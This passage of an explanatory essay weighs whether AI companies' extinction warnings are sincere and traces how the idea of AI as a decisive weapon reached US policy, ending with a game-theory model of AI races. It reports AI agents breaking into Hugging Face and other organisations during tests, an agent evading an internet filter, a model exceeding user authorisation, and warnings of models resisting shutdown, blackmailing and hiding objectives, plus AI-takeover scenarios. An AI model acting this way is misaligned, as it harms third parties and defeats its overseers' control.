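Defenders of the decision can argue that a precaution may be sincere even if it proves unnecessary. Sutskever had argued privately three years earlier that OpenAI should share less as its systems improved. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and said that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable. This has proved true of later models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, among other things.

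Nine months without strong evidence of misuse suggests that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but it does not show that OpenAI was pretending to worry. The company's statements were more cautious than the headlines. Still, the publicity did not hurt OpenAI, which fits Serazio's argument that a warning can advertise a product whatever its author intends.

### The case that warnings are bad for business

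Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thought that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians used the warnings from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses. The companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations, so a halt to data centre construction would hurt them badly. Kantrowitz thought the alarm might also spoil the share sales that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning.

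He calls the percentages in the researchers' forecasts guesswork, and notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast invitations, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. He still thinks many of them are sincere.

Kantrowitz and Serazio disagree mainly about how much a warning raises a company's value and how much it lowers that value by inviting restrictions. The investor who raised her valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion would return to $1.4 trillion if the warning also created a 44 per cent chance of restrictions that halved the company's value. If the chance were smaller, the warning would still raise her valuation. Nobody has measured either effect for a real AI company.

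Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, was a rough test of Kantrowitz's prediction. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17 per cent higher on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. The company and its founders raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, so the warnings did not frighten investors away.

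It is harder to tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers in early October thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but lowered their estimates after Anthropic briefed them on its finances and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) includes worries about debt and fear of a political crackdown on AI among the reasons AI shares had been swinging. The warnings may have contributed to that fear, as Kantrowitz expected, but investors had several other reasons to be nervous.

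### What each explanation predicts

If the companies' warnings were only a sales pitch, their record should look different from that of people who believed what they said.

| Evidence | If the warnings are a sales pitch | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Milder than the public ones | About as worried as the public ones |
| Timing | Warnings cluster around fundraising | Warnings follow new systems and incidents, even at awkward moments |
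| Costs | Companies give up little and drop promises that become expensive | Companies give up time, sales or their lead |

Private statements suggest that the warnings are sincere. Altman and Musk were exchanging worried emails about AI in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. In 2023, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose spent time at Anthropic and found that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there (quoted in Willison, 2023). The staff knew they were talking to a reporter, so their comments are weaker evidence than the emails.

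After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. The State of AI quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A company that sells itself as the careful one would be unlikely to advertise this. Olson's point about conceding weaknesses could explain some such admissions, but it is strained here. Coxon also gave up money, since he left before the shares he had been promised became his, according to NDTV's September 2026 report on his resignation.

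The timing of warnings is much weaker evidence of motive, because a company that is nearly always raising money will usually be doing so when it issues a warning. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. The warnings of September 2026 came two months before its IPO, but they also came two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents, pursuing a goal in a test, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some evidence also counts against the sales-pitch explanation. Altman spoke of "existential risk" in 2023, but by April 2026, Olson wrote, such talk had gone out of fashion and AI executives were warning about jobs and cyberattacks instead. If talk of extinction helped to raise money, it is odd that they did less of it as they prepared to raise the largest sums. Olson's explanation is that the newer warnings come with a solution, such as Anthropic's offer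 to help other companies fix their software.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results, and OpenAI was using it to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

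On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

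These decisions slowed the companies in a close race, and a pure sales pitch would not have required them. But they are better evidence that the companies worried about agents breaking out of tests than that they believed AI could cause human extinction. Even a company indifferent to humanity's fate would have good reason to stop its software from breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back the successor, so it still had a leading product.

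Amodei asked for a broader slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised to match this. According to TheZvi, Anthropic's later filing showed that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

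Either motive could lead an executive to call for a joint slowdown. A sincere executive who thinks his rivals are less careful will want everyone to slow down together, because stopping alone would give them the lead. A cynical one would also like a joint slowdown, since the leading companies would keep their positions and it might hold back newcomers. The sacrifices a company makes on its own are therefore better evidence of its motives, and in 2026 these amounted to some weeks of training and one postponed model.

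On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most important promise to bear such a cost, a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The new version instead offered regular risk reports, outside reviews in some cases and a list of safety goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, notes that the company raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion. The essay describes a longer decline. In October 2024 Anthropic had replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies on their handling of risk, lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later.

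Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's reasoning may be sincere, because a pause by one laboratory might only leave the work to a less careful one. But that risk already existed when Anthropic promised to pause. It dropped the promise as pausing was becoming more expensive, as one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch.

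How much a company devotes to safety is another possible measure of its sincerity. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. This seems low for a company whose head of alignment research thinks AI has a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone within the decade. But one week may not be typical, and safety research may depend more on people than on computing power.

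### Extinction as a risk factor

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would handle the end of civilisation in such a document. Their answer became public on 26 October.

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's disclosure to investors deal with risks. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, devoted 38 pages of its prospectus to them. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision, and said that people inside the company shared this concern. It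 also warned that models might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail, and that they were getting better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic did not expect any single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, to be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

The State of AI had argued in September that the prospectus would be a better test of belief than a blog post. Talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had helped to distinguish its products. The prospectus was a document its directors had to sign, with large banks backing the sale. But companies also have a legal reason to list many dangers, because shareholders may sue over a risk that a company knew about and left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies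 commonly disclose a wide range of risks before an IPO. Including extinction shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it unwise to leave out, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the directors think extinction is.

TheZvi, who takes extinction risk very seriously, found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned it only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems of control as ordinary engineering. He thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction attracted investors, it had good reason to give the subject more space in a document written for them. Its restraint suggests that it saw the subject partly as a liability.

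Still, in a letter in the same document, the founders told investors that building AI meant harnessing "cognition itself", and that anything so powerful could do harm as well as good. Boston 25 News concluded that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, was in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company attracts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible choice, which only works if those customers think AI carries risks. So a moderate sense of danger may help Anthropic's sales, even if too much would hurt them.

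### Sincere people with something to sell

People who disagree about whether the warnings are sincere often disagree first about the technology. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace many disputes between critics of AI companies and people who fear extinction to the question of how likely AI is to escape human control. Each side's answer affects whom it trusts. An intelligent executive who warns about uncontrollable AI looks like a liar to people who think it practically impossible, but the warning needs no special explanation for those who think it likely. Bristow and colleagues also say that people in the field still dispute whether companies benefit from talk of extinction.

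A company can benefit from a belief without anyone in it lying. Selection can fill a laboratory with people who think they can handle a powerful AI, and it also works through funding and promotion. Among honest people who fear AI, only those who think a careful company could make it safe will ask investors for money to build it. Such a founder then promotes the staff who can explain her reasons well to customers and officials. After ten years, an outsider finds a rich company whose staff hold beliefs that suit its business, and suspects that they invented those beliefs for money.

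Money can still affect what such a founder thinks later. Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the IPO price, and they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. With that much money involved, it would take unusual honesty to conclude that the company should not exist. They can keep believing that AI is dangerous, because their work depends just as much on believing that the danger is smaller if they build it.

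There is stronger evidence that many people in the laboratories sincerely fear AI than that they sincerely believe the world is safer with their company in the race. The emails, the resignations and the warnings from current staff all suggest that the fear is real, though that doesn't make their forecasts accurate. The second belief is much more convenient for them, and one of the best reasons Anthropic had given outsiders to believe it was a promise to stop when its safeguards fell short.

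## How did the idea of AI as a decisive weapon reach governments?

AI companies have sought public money, scarce chips and favourable laws as well as investors. Since 2017, they and their allies have often told American officials that AI could decide the contest between the United States and China. The strongest version of this claim is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Many who developed this argument also thought that superintelligence might kill everyone, but officials could ignore that warning and still accept the claims about its power.

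### From a small lead to a decisive one

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains one of the fullest versions of the argument. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

The argument has three steps. In the first, AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times a person's pace. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

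In the second step, a small lead becomes a large one. If a country's AI takes over research six months before its rival's does, and makes research ten times faster, the country will make what used to be five years' progress in those six months. The rival can then speed up too and stay only six months behind, but its systems will be as inferior as five-year-old systems used to be. The gap would shrink if progress levelled off or if the rival stole the leader's models.

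In the third step, the leader turns better AI into military power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's power and water systems. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel out its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile. They compare the sole owner of a superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

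The conclusion depends on all three steps. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, should give the whole argument a 12.5% chance.

### Four versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in 2024 with his essay "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI to provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he also thought the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computers and power stations to beat China.

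Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" the same year in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. A group of allied countries would expand their AI quickly and keep the most important chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military.

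In "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They keep building AI because they fear losing to China. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "Race", the AI takes over and humanity dies out.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that trying to win the race to superintelligence might start a conflict. If one country seemed close, its rivals would expect either to live at its mercy or to suffer when it lost control of the AI. To prevent both outcomes, they would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues called this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it already restrained the leading AI powers, and wanted governments to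 keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance what would provoke an attack. They also expected any country that let AI research run at full speed to lose control of the result.

All four texts treat superintelligence as enormously powerful. Aschenbrenner and Amodei thought a lead over China was worth having, though Amodei wanted a coalition to hold it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the United States to compete but not seek a monopoly. In one ending of "AI 2027", the AI itself gains the decisive advantage.

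### Would the weapon be decisive?

The political scientist Alex Weisiger asks what AGI could do in a war, without taking a position on whether it is near. His paper *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses the "wonder-weapons" that people expect AGI to produce. He argues that intelligence has limits when the enemy is also trying to win. Germany defeated France in 1940 through a deception that could have ended with its own army surrounded. An AGI might have found the best available gamble, but that gamble could still have failed.

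Faster decisions would help a military, but its opponents can adapt, as each side in Ukraine has done by using jamming and netting against the other's drones. A winner would also have to govern the people it defeated. Lack of firepower was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, includes a chapter on nuclear weapons by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, without having tested the plan on the real enemy, while the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its systems off computer networks.

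A simple calculation supports him. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even if the chance for each launcher is 99.9 per cent, there is almost one chance in ten that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy a city. But these figures hold only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A flaw in a shared command system might disable all 100 at once, and a superintelligence might be good at finding such flaws.

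Weisiger accepts that cyberattacks are where AGI could most clearly outperform people, but says it would have no reliable way into systems disconnected from outside networks. But disconnecting a system does not fully protect it. Investigators think the Stuxnet worm got into a disconnected Iranian plant on a USB stick.

Fearon's argument is a strong objection to the idea of a strategic monopoly, but a much weaker one to subnuclear dominance. A state that could black out its rival's cities would have great leverage even if the rival kept its nuclear missiles, though the risk of retaliation would limit how far it could use that leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention superweapons that nobody can yet foresee. Nobody can rule these out, but the same could once have been said of the X-ray laser and the hafnium bomb, and neither became a working weapon.

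### A sales pitch and a commission

In 2017 the Chinese government announced its aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Two years earlier Altman had proposed his own Manhattan Project to Elon Musk, with Google as the rival.

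Other executives made the same comparison for different purposes. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, gave such warnings official standing in 2021. Many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission told Congress that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to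 $1.8 billion in 2024.

None of these recommendations depended on AGI, and a general who expected AI only to improve targeting and logistics could have supported them all. The commission's work therefore shows that officials had accepted a technological race with China, but not that they believed AI would decide it.

### Chips and fellowships

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. WIRED traced the policy to several people who had worked together at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House.

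Transformer argues that fear of AGI was part of the motive. Matheny's career makes this plausible, but a government worried only about missiles and codebreaking would also have wanted to keep the best chips from China.

The evidence is better for the period after ChatGPT's release. Transformer reports that the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first became popular among officials and their advisers. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's most senior officials had come back to China.

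The foundation Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, also funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. An office without an AI specialist could get one through the fellowship, and would probably ask that person first about AI bills. An official who heard similar advice from a fellow, a CSET analyst and a RAND researcher might count three independent opinions, although the same foundation supported all three.

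The funding did not determine everyone's conclusions. Open Philanthropy is also a donor to the RAND initiative that helped commission Fearon's chapter. Congress did need people who understood AI, regardless of who paid for them.

Transformer has a stake in this history too. Its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor co-wrote the forthcoming paper that supplied much of the article. The article openly names the foundation among those who shaped Biden's policy, which it did not have to do. Still, its argument that talk of a race prevents international cooperation suits a foundation concerned with global catastrophe.

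Officials also heard warnings about AI's danger in the same years. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the American government, according to Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the government's main AI agency that year. Officials who took away only the claim about AI's power had usually had a chance to hear the warnings too.

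### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build superhuman AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this would be a disaster. They described the government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound full of top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find the compound, they argued, and China would attack or sabotage it rather than wait for the United States to finish.

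Hendrycks and colleagues also used the original Manhattan Project to show how much risk people might accept in a race. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who had warned in 1942 of German atomic bombs, decided that any chance above three in a million was too high, and calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that leaders racing to build superintelligence might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

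Few people in power were likely to read that comparison, but far more probably saw the full-page advertisement that Wang placed in The Washington Post in January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Its message to the president was "America Must Win the AI War", and it linked to a letter with a five-point plan. A few months later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for AI dominance could provoke attacks.

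The two don't quite contradict each other, because the paper also urged the United States to make more chips and use AI in its armed forces. But a slogan on one newspaper page is too short to explain why winning might be dangerous.

### A race without AGI

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. The Trump administration now justified removing rules by citing the race with China, which the Biden administration had used as a reason to restrict chip exports.

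Some of the new officials rejected the first premise of the decisive-advantage argument, that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If no country is about to build AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China and more reason to sell American technology everywhere. Sacks said that winning the AI race meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, called the export controls "misguided".

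Krishnan overstated his case by saying "proven wrong", since a slow year for AI can refute only a forecast for that year. He had also been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against AI safety laws, and people who think AGI is far away have less reason to want such laws. The proponents had interests too. His objection still shows that Washington never fully accepted their argument.

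The AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Officials still wanted to win this race, even though they expected less of AGI and had dropped the proponents' reason for thinking that the race would have a permanent winner. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

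### Turning an issue into a security threat

Political scientists call this kind of argument securitization. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to a country's security, and if the audience agrees, the government can take measures that would normally meet resistance. The term applies whether or not the threat is real, as long as people start treating the issue as an emergency instead of an ordinary political dispute.

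Altman's 2017 pitch seems to have failed. At least one official did not believe him, and OpenAI later got its money from Microsoft. Opponents of California's SB 1047 were more successful in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill.

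When the Trump administration asked for comments on its plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Copyright disputes are normally between authors and the people who use their work, but treating them as part of a contest with China makes an author who wants to be paid seem like an obstacle to national security. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

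Jon Lindsay, who also studied Stuxnet, thinks AGI is a clear case of securitization. He argues that AI companies gain from both hopes and fears about superintelligence, while defence contractors and the officials who buy from them gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. He also finds contradictions in a book by Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which forecasts that AI will be both a source of order and a destabilising force. Some of these are alternatives rather than contradictions. For instance, a writer can consistently expect either an uncontrolled AI or one all-powerful country without knowing which will happen.

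Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. His main reason is that computers do not care about anything and so cannot make the judgements about values and goals needed to direct a war. This is a good reason to keep human commanders. But a program does not need to care about a war to break into an enemy's network, and the government using it can supply the goals. Lindsay's evidence about incentives is much stronger than his evidence that AGI is impossible.

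*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) suggests that stories about AI also narrow the options governments consider. It compares three manifestos: one by people who fear extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and one by critics concerned with present harms. It concludes that all three movements tend to make AI's path look fixed in advance. Readers then see few choices beyond strict control, no control or outright refusal. But three manifestos cannot show what officials read or rejected, and many California legislators supported a moderate option, a bill on safety tests.

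### Who gained

Transformer lists several people and organisations that promoted these ideas and also gained money or influence:

| Who | What they argued | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | America must own AI before China and Russia do | Government contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | China was outspending the United States on AI | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | The free world's survival depends on beating China to AGI | An investment fund of over $1.5 billion |
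| Open Philanthropy and its grantees | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Influence on Biden's advisers and fellows in Congress |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Safety laws would help China | A former partner, Krishnan, in the White House |

The argument did not necessarily produce these gains. Palantir had sold software to the government for years before anyone in Washington talked about AGI. Aschenbrenner's fund invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, so he is betting on his own forecast, as a sincere believer might. The argument also cost some companies money. Nvidia lost sales in China because of the export controls, and it then cited the race in arguing against the controls.

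### "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should stop saying "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he wanted people to call it "super intelligence" instead. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to make the change.

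The order requires federal agencies to use the new name wherever the law allows. Trump praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no danger in the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now, "super intelligence" means what an existing law defines as artificial intelligence. That definition probably includes an agency's spam filter, because it covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

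Nick Bostrom and others had usually written about superintelligence to warn of it. There is no sign that Trump took the word from them. He wanted a name that sounded powerful. At the time, 71 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter controls on AI, and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he called the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but had repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax". He had accepted claims about the technology's power while openly rejecting claims that it was dangerous.

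Even so, he had not adopted the whole idea of a decisive weapon. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and the Pentagon's technology chief is a member. But Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that the other two members are the head of the consumer protection agency and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will reach out to consumers and religious organisations. A secret race for a superweapon would be unlikely to involve these two officials or this kind of outreach.

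Trump's own posts are often about money. In one from early November, quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he wrote that states wanting to be rich should welcome the technology because "They are GOLD".

Officials still share some of the concern about danger, but in a narrower form. In September, executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on outside reviews and internal checks, with cyberattacks among the main risks it addresses. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had asked for it. Clayton said his group would examine existing law and what Congress might do, but nobody has given the group a role in enforcing the accord.

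Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect the technology from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The best-known AI incidents of that summer had involved the companies' own agents breaking into other people's systems, but the department presented the danger as bad people getting hold of a good technology. This view is easier to reconcile with an AI race, because a government can promise to catch criminals and spies without slowing its own companies down.

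### How proponents answer

By late 2026, some people who thought AI might be powerful enough to decide a conflict were arguing against a race. Christiano had left his government post and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is one person's judgement, and most forecasters would give a much lower figure.

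In lectures introduced in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano describes the advantages AI might have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. This partly answers Weisiger, who mostly considers the limits of one kind of advantage at a time, because billions of fast-thinking agents might combine these advantages. For example, an AI that could not reach a disconnected computer might persuade or pay an employee to carry a file to it. Christiano's argument still depends on the first step, the acceleration of AI research, and he had to extrapolate to estimate how far that would go.

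Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano also discussed a claim by the evaluation group METR that AI progress had doubled (TheZvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Even if this means that research is moving twice as fast, it is well short of the tenfold speedup in Hendrycks and colleagues' example.

Christiano's view also undermines the idea that a country could safely hold this advantage. He thinks the companies' security is so weak that China could steal a superintelligence while the Americans were building it, which might erase the lead in the second step. He also expects people to lose control of AI if they build it as fast as they can. He therefore wants the laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

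People who doubt that AI progress will accelerate so soon can take the possibility seriously too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 per cent chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent. Both thought that even Erdil's estimate called for serious planning, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

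Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, also changed his emphasis. In November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence, and asked the industry to question whether building one was inevitable. He still believed AI could give people a better future. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted his opening words, "Superintelligence is arriving", and clarified that he was not using the word as the president's new name for AI.

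## Can belief in an AI race or superweapon make itself true?

Americans who want their country to race for superintelligence often argue that China will build it anyway, and people in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. Each government might then race only because it expects the other to, and once both were racing, each would think its fear had been justified. A simple model from game theory shows when this can happen.

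### Two states and one choice

Two states each choose, at the same time, whether to race to build advanced AI or pace themselves, which means going slowly enough to make it safe. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for State A and the second is how good it is for State B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both pace. But suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will race. On average, A can then expect:

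- from pacing: 3 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 3 − 3p
- from racing: 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 2 − p

Racing is better when 2 − p is greater than 3 − 3p, or when p is above 50 per cent. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will race, it expects 1.4 from racing and 1.2 from pacing, so it races. B may have meant to pace, but when it learns that A is racing, it races too, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A's belief was false at first but came true because A acted on it, as in Merton's bank run. Trust can also be self-fulfilling, since two states that expect each other to pace will both pace.

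Now suppose both states come to believe that AI is a superweapon and that a lone racer would therefore get 5 instead of 2. Each now expects 5 − 4p on average from racing, which is more than the 3 − 3p it expects from pacing, whatever p is. A state should then race even if it is certain its rival will pace. Both states race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing.

One state's belief in a superweapon can start a race, even though it can't make the weapon decisive. If only A thinks racing alone is worth 5, A races, and B then gets 1 by racing too or 0 by holding back, so B races. If racing alone was really worth only 2, both states would still have raced, and they would have found out too late that they had nothing to gain.

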